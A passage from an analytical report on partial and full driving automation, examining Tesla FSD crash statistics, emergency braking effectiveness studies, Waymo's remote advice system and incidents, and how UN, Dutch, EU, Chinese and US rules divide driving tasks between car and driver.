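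Another match shows that "engaged" can be misleading on its own. Electrek found that a Model 3 had been travelling at 104 mph with driver assistance on before it left the road in Clute, Texas. Police suspected that the driver had a medical emergency. In Katy, the system was also on, but the driver was pressing the accelerator all the way down.

The disclosures show that driver assistance was involved in more deaths than the public knew about, but they give very little information about what it did. Tesla has the recordings that could answer most of these questions. It may have fair commercial reasons to protect details of its software, but a competitor would probably learn little from knowing whether a car had stopped by itself. The Dutch regulator that approved FSD in April 2026 has also kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, according to Popa.

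### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. Sina reports that drivers had covered more than 10 billion miles with FSD by May 2026, and that Tesla counted one major collision every 5.3 million miles. At that rate, 10 billion miles would include about 1,900 major collisions.

Tesla divides the miles driven with FSD on by the number of collisions and compares the result with an estimate for all US drivers. It counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. That window is reasonable because it includes crashes in which the driver took over too late, though it is much shorter than the 30 seconds NHTSA uses.

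A letter from the Office of Senator Markey quotes two claims that Tesla's leaders have based on such figures. The company's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". These claims are inconsistent, because 85% fewer crashes means driving about 6.7 times as far between crashes, and driving ten times as far would mean 90% fewer.

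The most common objection, which Sina sets out, is that people use driver assistance mostly on simple roads such as motorways, where crashes are rarer for everyone. Suppose drivers crash every 2 million miles on motorways and every 500,000 miles elsewhere. Someone who does 80% of their driving on motorways would crash every 1.25 million miles, and someone who does 30% there would crash every 645,000. The first driver looks about twice as safe but is no better at driving. This objection was stronger against Autopilot, because people also use FSD in towns. On these invented figures, a driver who never left the motorway would look at most four times as safe as one who never used it, so the mix of roads would not explain Tesla's whole advantage.

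Other differences also bias the comparison in FSD's favor. Teslas are newer than the average American car and have emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Their owners are less likely to be teenagers, who crash more than any other age group. Comparing FSD with manual driving in the same cars would remove much of this bias, but drivers also choose when to use the system. Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees switched it off in bad weather, on unfamiliar roads and wherever they expected it to fail. Miles driven in the worst conditions therefore tend to count as manual.

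The figures measure the car and the driver together, which is the objection most relevant to how the two divide the work. If drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes that FSD would otherwise cause, a car that has a major collision every 5.3 million miles with a supervisor would have one about every 530,000 miles alone. Nobody outside Tesla knows the true fraction. The combined figure is the right one for an owner deciding whether to use FSD while watching carefully, provided the comparison is fair, but it is not evidence that the driver can watch less.

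### Whether a better system is safer to supervise

Some people expect supervision to become safer as the system improves, because the driver will have fewer mistakes to catch. Opponents reply that drivers stop watching when the car almost never makes a mistake, so they miss more of the mistakes that remain.

Both effects can be real, and the outcome depends on which is larger. The number of crashes is roughly the number of dangerous errors multiplied by the fraction the driver misses. The figures below are invented.

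| | Dangerous errors | Driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Better version, driver a little less alert | 1 per 10,000 miles | 5% | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| Better version, driver much less alert | 1 per 10,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles |

A tenfold improvement in the car makes driving more dangerous only if the share of its errors that the driver misses rises more than tenfold. That share cannot exceed 100%, which limits the harm from inattention. In this example, once the car makes fewer than one dangerous error in 100,000 miles, it is safer than the earlier version even if nobody is watching. The danger lies in the intermediate range of reliability that Wiener and Curry warned about.

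Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, described being caught in that range in an essay for *The Atlantic*, summarised by Carscoops. After months of uneventful trips, he had grown comfortable using FSD away from motorways. He was driving his children through residential streets when the car made a turn, the steering wheel jerked, and within seconds his Model X hit a concrete wall. Everyone in the car walked away from the crash.

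Krikorian argues that such systems drive well enough for people to stop actively driving, then depend on them to regain control within moments. He uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the driver ends up with the blame. His account is persuasive partly because he crashed despite knowing the problem professionally. But it is one driver's account of one crash, without published data from the car. It does not show that he was less attentive than he would have been with a worse system, or that a fully alert driver could have taken the wheel in time.

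Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews suggest that the worse system, FSD Beta, did keep drivers busy. They disengaged it often and described frustration and distrust, and some deliberately explored the limits of each new release. This didn't necessarily make them safe, since many disengagements were responses to something the car did or that the driver feared it would do. The Swedish test-track drivers, whose car had driven almost perfectly for half an hour, showed how quickly a reliable car can lead people to wait. Neither study followed the same drivers as their cars improved.

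The data to test this probably exist. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD each month and, for each incident, the software version, the car's estimate of the driver's attentiveness, and when the driver braked or steered. Comparing versions could show whether drivers miss a growing share of errors as the software improves, but only if Tesla also has some record of the errors that drivers caught.

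## Reversed roles: automatic braking for drivers, human advice for driverless cars

With FSD, the car drives and the person may have only a second or two to catch its mistakes. In two other arrangements, the machine does the urgent work. In most new cars, a person can do all the driving and the car brakes if a collision is imminent. In Waymo's driverless taxis, the car does all the driving, and a person in an office responds to its requests for help with unclear scenes.

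### Help that arrives only in an emergency

Electronic stability control was an early success for automatic braking for drivers. It uses sensors to compare where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the two differ because the car has begun to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to turn the car back toward where the driver is steering, which no driver can do with a single brake pedal. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated in 2010 that stability control roughly halved the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. US law has required it on new cars since the 2012 model year.

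Automatic emergency braking is a harder task, because the system has to recognise what is ahead of the car as well as measure what the car is doing. Its great advantage is that it reacts faster than a driver. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) looks up to find a stopped car 25 metres ahead. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, only 5 metres are left, and even with hard braking the driver hits the car at about 22 mph. A system that starts braking within 0.3 seconds stops with nearly 10 metres to spare.

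The driver also has to keep driving. In the study by Carsten and colleagues, people who had to steer hardly watched more television than in fully manual driving. If the emergency system misses a hazard, the driver is no worse off than in an ordinary car, unless having the system has made them careless. Wiener's warning about people coming to rely on the alarm applies here too. But a system that brakes once in several years gives a driver little chance to get used to it, whereas adaptive cruise control slows the car many times a day.

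Toyota's research institute, led by the roboticist Gill Pratt, proposed extending this with a concept called Guardian. The driver would control the car at all times, and the software would correct or add to the driver's inputs when it predicted a crash. Pratt compared it to a fighter aircraft, where the pilot moves the stick but a computer works out how to move the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft within safe limits. In 2019, Toyota said its engineers had used recordings of a three-car crash on a Californian motorway to stage a similar one on a test track. The Guardian car escaped by accelerating, which ordinary emergency braking cannot do.

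Guardian was a research concept, so there are no crash statistics for it. It would need to perceive traffic nearly as well as a self-driving car and infer what the driver was trying to do. A system that can steer and accelerate can prevent more crashes than one that only brakes, but can also do more damage if it misinterprets the road.

### Speed, darkness and stationary vehicles

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so an emergency braking system has to recognise a hazard from much further away on a fast road. With the same 0.3-second delay, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and 71 metres from 70 mph.

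In 2022 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested cars from four makers. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) reported that the cars' emergency braking did not reliably prevent crashes at the higher speeds where most road deaths occur. Emergency braking has particular difficulty with stationary vehicles, as the Ford crashes showed.

Automatic braking is also worse in the dark, especially at detecting pedestrians. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), AAA found that pedestrian braking at night had improved by 2025 but still varied widely between models.

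### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

The largest recent estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matched these with police crash reports from 16 states.

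The crash reports do not show how far each car had travelled. The analysts therefore used crashes in which the car was hit from behind as a stand-in for how much it was on the road, because its own emergency braking should not affect them. Suppose cars without emergency braking hit others 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, while cars with it hit others only 500 times. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, which the analysts would count as a 50% reduction. They also adjusted for the driver's age, the car's age, the weather and other factors.

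| Crash type | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Running into the vehicle ahead, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Running into the vehicle ahead, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

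The benefit was smaller in the dark and in the worst rear-end crashes. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes may be harder to prevent because they often involve high speed or an impaired driver. The overall reduction was larger with newer systems, rising from 45.5% for cars from 2015–2017 to 51.6% for those from 2021–2023. A later PARTS study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that cars with emergency braking made up an unusually large share of the cars that ran into others on curves, on slippery roads, and when the driver was older.

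The narrow confidence intervals reflect the size of the sample and don't cover errors in the method. If automatic braking makes a car more likely to get hit from behind, for instance, the method would count those extra crashes as extra driving and overstate the benefit. The study also had no data on whether drivers had switched the system off, and cars with it off would make the system look less effective than it is. Carmakers helped direct the research, but independent work by IIHS has also found that the systems prevent about half of rear-end crashes.

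The estimates for pedestrians agree less well. Axios cites IIHS research from 2022 that found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, about three times the PARTS figure. The two studies covered different sets of cars, and it is unclear which figure better represents the average car on sale today.

Insurance claims also show a benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, studied Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that cars with only front emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and those with the fullest set of features had 39% fewer. Part of that difference came from emergency braking when reversing, which prevents bumps in car parks. The cars with more features were also newer and had better versions of front braking. A warning for tired or distracted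 drivers did not reduce claims further, though it may have sounded too rarely to matter.

### The search for a benefit from partial automation

Partial automation could plausibly prevent crashes as well, by keeping a longer gap to the car ahead and holding the car in its lane. HLDI (2019) reported early evidence from insurance data that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, was preventing crashes.

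HLDI's 2021 results did not support that finding. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage claims, but those that also had ProPILOT Assist had no further reduction. BMWs with warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's partial automation did not reduce claims further.

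Even the apparent benefit of BMW's adaptive cruise control may have come from better emergency braking. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had emergency braking that used a camera as well as radar. On some models this braking worked at any speed, while the radar-only version stopped working above 35 mph.

Jessica Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, then looked for a benefit where it was most likely to appear. She used police reports from 17 states and mileage estimates based on odometer readings. She counted only crashes on motorways and similar roads, and only the types that partial automation might prevent. She compared cars with partial automation to cars with only the crash-avoidance features. For BMWs, she left out rear-end crashes because of the difference in emergency braking.

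If the automation was preventing crashes, the difference should have appeared on fast roads and mostly disappeared on local streets, where people rarely use it. Cicchino therefore repeated the analysis for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

| Cars with partial automation, compared with crash avoidance alone | Motorways and similar roads | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
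| Nissan Rogue, lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |
| BMW, lane-departure crashes | 11% fewer, not significant | No significant difference |

The Rogues with partial automation crashed less, but the difference was at least as large on the slow roads, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of it. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, because the lane-departure difference was greatest in the dark. IIHS (2024) notes that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of the two kinds of headlight. Headlights are a weaker explanation for rear-end crashes, since the car in front has its own lights. People who pay extra for the system may also drive more carefully.

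The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Cicchino cites data from General Motors showing that 28% of cars with its Super Cruise system never used it, and that the drivers who used it had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on suitable roads, which is about 29% of such miles across all the cars. If such a system cut crashes by 20% while it was on, cars that had it would crash only about 6% less on those roads. For BMWs, Cicchino's results were compatible with effects from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more. The study could also have missed a modest increase in danger for the same reason.

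In the newer PARTS study, cars with lane warnings and corrective steering ran off the road 5.3% less than cars with neither. The reduction was 4.4% for cars that also had lane centring, so lane centring added no detectable benefit. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction with all three features was larger, at 12%, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 21.2%.

Emergency braking is easier to study because most drivers leave it on all the time, so some of the contrast between the two technologies reflects how often people use them. But buyers have good evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes and no convincing evidence yet that partial automation does.

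### Google's commuters

Google faced this choice in 2012, when its self-driving car project was considering a system for motorways that a driver would supervise. That autumn, it let several employees commute in its self-driving Lexuses. According to Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, each employee drove to the motorway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google had warned them that the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. A camera in each car recorded them.

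The employees loved it and said they arrived home refreshed. When the engineers watched the recordings, they saw people relaxing and paying little attention to the road. One turned all the way around to look for a phone charger on the back seat. In an October 2015 report that Nautilus quotes, Google concluded that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works". The company decided to develop only cars that needed no human intervention, and had already shown a prototype with no steering wheel in 2014.

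The trial was weak as an experiment. Google's account gives no figures for how often people looked away, and the trial included no comparison with the same employees driving manually. The cars also lacked a modern driver monitoring system to warn someone who turned round. But the employees had been told about the risks and knew that a camera was filming them, which makes their behaviour more worrying.

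Nautilus also describes a small test-track study at Virginia Tech in which 58% of the 12 drivers watched some of a DVD while the car kept itself in lane. The researchers had supplied the entertainment and encouraged the drivers to act as if they were on a long trip, so they may have been more willing to watch than they would have been on their own.

### How a Waymo car gets advice

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. It still uses people, but their job is now to advise the cars remotely. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks with unusually arranged cones, which can send a remote agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Before answering, the agent can watch and rewind live video from the car and view a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected.

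In harder cases, the agent can propose a path. Waymo shows an example in which a lorry blocks a car on a narrow street. The agent suggests that the car let the lorry through by using a private driveway, which it would not normally do. The software checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and can delay or reject it, for instance because a cyclist is coming.

In a letter to US senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Waymo said its agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate the cars. The closest they come is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said nobody had used it outside training.

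Agents do not watch the cars continuously either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They usually take a few seconds to answer a question, and most of the time the software resolves it before the answer arrives. Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. At 30 mph, a car travels 67 metres in 5 seconds, so advice would come far too late to save a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it.

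This makes the arrangement very different from Level 2. The car can slow down or stop while it waits, and Waymo says it can find a place to pull over if it loses the connection. The person therefore has time to look at the scene and think. By Bainbridge's test, human judgement is acceptable here because the process can wait for it.

The NTSB reported that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child, who had minor injuries. The car's automated system handled the emergency, and the remote agent became involved only after the crash, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. The preliminary facts do not establish whether an attentive human driver would have avoided the child.

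### Waymo's crash record

The most useful independent comparison is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without anyone at the wheel in that time. They were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
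|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, on a small sample |

The main difficulty was making the two sets of records comparable. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. IIHS researchers read each company report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the companies' crashes with the automation on qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, and human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. A stricter or looser judgement could change the result, but Waymo's count would have to triple to remove the difference. Because the count is small, chance alone leaves the true reduction uncertain, at anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

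The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller. The sample is also too small to compare deaths. Axios gives the 2025 US rate as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to about half a death in 50 million miles. Waymo's own figure, in its letter to Markey, is 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 127 million miles.

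Waymo's figures, unlike Tesla's for FSD, do not depend on a supervisor who catches the car's mistakes at the last moment. But they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the way Waymo divides the work between human and machine, because its cars also carry more sensors than most private cars and operate only in areas the company has prepared for.

### Wrong answers and long queues

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

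This is a small but clear case of priority inversion, because the car had already done the safe thing and a person's wrong answer overrode it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars will reject dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, at least for questions of this kind. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its own evidence was unclear. A safer rule would be to stay stopped unless the car's software and the agent both determined that it could go.

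Waymo's problems with school buses went beyond remote advice. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Unfamiliarity with American traffic law is a fair concern, though the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. The longer signal delay from abroad matters less, because it adds about a tenth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds.

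All seven companies Markey asked refused to disclose how often their cars receive human help, which is a more serious gap in the evidence. Waymo argues that the number of requests is misleading because its cars resolve most of them on their own. It could avoid that problem by publishing how often an agent's advice changed what a car did.

The safety researcher Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for tens of seconds while it asks for help. This is an overstatement in most cases, since the agent isn't responsible for watching the road or preventing a collision. But in Austin the agent took over part of hazard detection, because the agent's answer determined whether the car treated the bus as something to stop for.

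The arrangement also depends on cars not all needing help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, but some asked for confirmation first. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo's explanation that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. Some of the stopped taxis blocked others. If 70 agents took 20 seconds over each question, they could answer 210 a minute, and a thousand questions arriving together would take nearly five minutes to clear. Waiting that long is unlikely to hurt a car's passengers, but the stopped car may block an ambulance.

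### Reaching more cars

The best argument for partial automation is that it can reach ordinary drivers much sooner than driverless cars can. IIHS found that more than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered it. Waymo had 3,000 cars in six American cities in February 2026, driving about 4 million miles a week. That is around 0.007% of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, so even very safe driverless taxis prevent few crashes nationally.

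A small benefit spread across many cars could easily prevent more crashes than Waymo's cars did. If partial automation cut crashes by 5% on a tenth of all miles, it would prevent about a hundred times as many as they did at that scale, assuming crashes were spread evenly over those miles. But if drivers' inattention raised the crash rate by 5% instead, partial automation would cause about that many extra crashes.

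Emergency braking can also reach millions of cars, and the evidence that it prevents crashes is much stronger. A carmaker can sell it without lane centring or adaptive cruise control, so partial automation should be judged by what those features add. They may make a long drive less tiring, but the crash studies have not yet shown that they make it safer.

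## How rules and safety ratings assign the tasks

Carmakers can sell partial automation without showing that it prevents crashes, but many countries regulate how the system must work with its driver. In Europe, an authority has to approve a system before it goes on sale. In the United States, as the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards. China has drafted a mandatory standard. All three leave the driver responsible for detecting hazards, but they differ in how closely the car must monitor the driver and what it must do when the driver fails.

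### UN Regulation 171

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs an agreement under which most of Europe, Japan and many other countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", its name for Level 2 systems. The original version took effect in September 2024.

The car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The regulation sets these limits for a driver who keeps looking away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h.

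| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control | 397 m |
| 18 s | Start bringing itself to a stop | 550 m |

A car travelling at 110 km/h needs about 104 metres to stop, including the distance it covers during a 1.5-second reaction. A car that only just met the first limit of 5 seconds could therefore alert the driver too late, and so could BlueCruise, which has the same limit.

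Regulation 171 is stricter about brief looks at the road. The 0.2-second look that reset BlueCruise's timer is only the minimum, and the look must last long enough for the situation. Manufacturers also need a strategy for drivers who repeatedly glance away, as the San Antonio driver did. But the regulation sets no limit on the total time spent looking away, like Euro NCAP's 10 seconds in any 30, so protection against repeated glances depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the authority accepts.

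Its introduction acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged.

The rules on emergency braking are firmer. A Level 2 car must have it, and the Level 2 system must not suppress it and can switch on only if emergency braking is working. This rules out an arrangement like Uber's, in which one automatic system disabled another's braking. It also appears to rule out the American BlueCruise option of driving hands-free with emergency braking switched off.

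Manufacturers must also document for the authority which system takes priority when several could control the car. This is the regulation's closest equivalent to the priorities a programmer assigns to a computer's tasks, but manufacturers do not have to publish this documentation.

The driver has priority over the car. If the driver presses the accelerator harder than the system would, this still overrides the system's speed control, as it did in Key Largo, and the system can keep steering. The regulation therefore does little to prevent a mistaken or forgotten foot on the accelerator from blocking the system's speed control.

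Its minimum lockout is also weak. If the driver's inattention triggers the car's stopping procedure more than once, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car. Restarting is not much harder than shifting into Park and back into Drive, which is how George McGee got around Autopilot's lockouts.

### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts

Under the original text, the driver had to command or confirm a lane change. The car had to prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or 10 if the driver was watching the road. Two later versions relaxed these rules.

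The first set of amendments, called the 01 series, became binding in September 2025. It allowed the car to start manoeuvres itself and to skip the requests for hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rules. A UN committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of an amendment, so the 02 series could not become binding before about the end of 2026.

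The new UN-endorsed rules for assisted driving allow a car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). During these manoeuvres, the driver's hands may be off the wheel on motorways but must stay on it everywhere else, including in cities.

This extends the pattern in which the machine decides and the driver checks. The regulation's main safeguard is that the car must tell the driver what it is about to do, at least 3 seconds ahead where possible. It must not begin the maneuver while it is warning the driver to pay attention. With 3 seconds' notice of a left turn like the one in Batavia, a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have 1.5 seconds to notice the message, understand it and check for oncoming traffic.

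Notice helps only with errors that the car can announce. The 2024 text defines a manoeuvre as at least partly leaving the lane or the direction of travel. A car that drives straight through a red light is not performing a manoeuvre, so it does not have to give notice. The driver still has to infer the mistake from the fact that the car is not braking.

At a UN meeting in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed stronger driver monitoring but warned that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This explains why the rules kept changing but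 leaves open whether anyone had the evidence China's representative asked about.

Delegates have also considered hands-free driving on "highway-like" roads. A proposed definition in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between directions, and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. This definition would exclude roads like those at Williston and Delray Beach, where lorries crossed in front of the Teslas.

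### Tesla's Dutch approval and the EU vote

RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's application relied partly on Regulation 171 and partly on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's approval rules. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that Article 39 lets a country approve technology that common EU rules don't yet cover. The approval applies only in the Netherlands unless other countries accept it or the EU extends it.

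Dutch drivers using FSD may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately. The car monitors their eyes and temporarily locks persistently inattentive drivers out of the system. RDW says the European software is not comparable to the American version, so the American investigations of FSD do not directly show how it performs in Europe.

RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and that testing took more than 3,000 hours. It also compared data from recent Teslas without FSD with data from test cars using FSD in Europe. That comparison would favour FSD if the people in the test cars supervised it more carefully than ordinary owners do.

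In April, RDW said that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in its later explanation it called FSD only "at least as safe".

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with FSD available in the Netherlands, without what RDW called "relevant incidents". At Tesla's own rate of one major collision every 5.3 million miles, we would expect about three, so a record of none is mildly encouraging if "relevant incidents" include all major collisions. The distance is far too short to measure deaths, since ordinary traffic would cause only about 0.16 at the 2025 American rate.

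ETSC sent RDW a list of objections in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked how the car detects that a driver's hands are available, what happens when the driver is holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed overreliance over weeks or months. ETSC also thought FSD went beyond even the 02 series. The question about phones is a good one because BlueCruise's camera failed to recognise a phone held in front of the driver. RDW has kept much of its evidence confidential, so outsiders cannot check the answers, but it requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually.

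RDW has since approved one change that directly reduces the risk. FSD in Europe could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Tesla asked to lower this margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, the change lowers the car's top speed from 75 to 55 km/h and shortens the distance a driver needs to react and stop from about 58 metres to 38. This gives the driver more time to catch any mistake the car makes.

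The EU has not yet approved FSD, which Tesla now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. National representatives may vote on it on 15 December 2026. They discussed it at two earlier meetings without voting (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). In late November, Prior (2026) counted 12 of the 27 member states in favour, three short of the number required. France's transport minister, who had refused the system in July, said on 4 December that France would vote for it (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*).

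France would bring the count to 13. Approval also requires the support of states with 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the population, and Germany's transport minister backed the system in October. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

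### China's mandatory standard

In April 2025, soon after the Anhui crash, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and testing unfinished software on customers. The first instruction addressed one likely cause of overreliance, since Xiaomi had advertised that its system could avoid roadworks.

In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2. It covers systems that keep to one lane, systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route, like the one in the Xiaomi. Manufacturers would have to pass track and road tests as well as an audit of their safety procedures. The system would have to monitor the driver's hands and gaze and lock out drivers who repeatedly ignored its warnings. It would also have to stay off outside the conditions it was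 designed for. The ministry planned to apply the standard from 2027. At the UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the country was still developing it.

Performance tests address Bainbridge's pattern more directly than driver monitoring does, because they can lead to cars that respond to some of the emergencies now left to the driver. How much they would have helped in Anhui depends on the conditions tested. A test with a stationary car in daylight would not show whether a system could detect a concrete barrier on an unlit road at 116 km/h and would then brake hard.

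Limits on where the system may be used have a similar weakness. A car with an accurate map can prevent the system from switching on outside the roads it was designed for, but roadworks can make a suitable road unsuitable overnight.

### The United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for partial automation, so a carmaker may sell a Level 2 system without any particular driver monitoring, speed limit or link to emergency braking. If the system proves dangerous, NHTSA can investigate it and seek a recall, as it did with Autopilot.

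NHTSA's main source of information is its crash-reporting order, Standing General Order 2021-01. The order doesn't regulate how cars are designed, and manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn of. The NTSB (2026) therefore asked NHTSA to require Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers automatically of reportable crashes. The NTSB also wants the cars' recorders to store driver alerts and whether each safety system was available, engaged or faulty.

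Finding out whether the division of work caused a crash requires better records, although they do not change who has which task. The NTSB asked for similar data in 2017, after the Williston crash. In 2026, it closed those recommendations as "unacceptable action" and replaced them.

The NTSB's other recommendations are aimed more directly at the division of work. They are not binding.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Likely effect in the BlueCruise crashes |
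|---|---|---|
| Keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use | Ford | None, because both drivers had left it on |
| Limit speeding according to the system's capabilities, the traffic and the road | Ford | Large in Philadelphia, uncertain in San Antonio |
| Set top speeds for automation according to what the whole system can do | US Department of Transportation | Possibly large in both |
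| Warn about accumulated short glances | Ford and NHTSA | Probably another warning in San Antonio |
| Distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it | Ford and NHTSA | Possibly a warning in Philadelphia |

Tying the top speed to capability fits Bainbridge's pattern best. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles. If Ford had limited hands-free driving to that speed, the car could at least have attempted a response throughout hands-free driving. Success would still have depended on the sensors, which detected the Elantra in Philadelphia very late.

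The recommendations on monitoring leave the driver to handle the emergency but are meant to make the driver better prepared for it. The NTSB also repeated an older recommendation that new cars detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Such a system might have helped more in Philadelphia than any change to BlueCruise, and it would have applied even if the driver had been steering herself.

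FMVSS 127, the emergency braking standard due in September 2029, assigns more emergency braking to the machine. NHTSA issued it in April 2024 and gave small manufacturers an extra year to comply. Cars must brake for other vehicles at up to 90 mph and avoid hitting them in tests at up to 62 mph. They must also brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, with tests in both daylight and darkness. The rule applies whether or not a Level 2 system is on, so it also helps inattentive drivers of ordinary cars. It covers FSD's errors at junctions only where they lead to a collision that the braking system can detect.

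### Safety ratings

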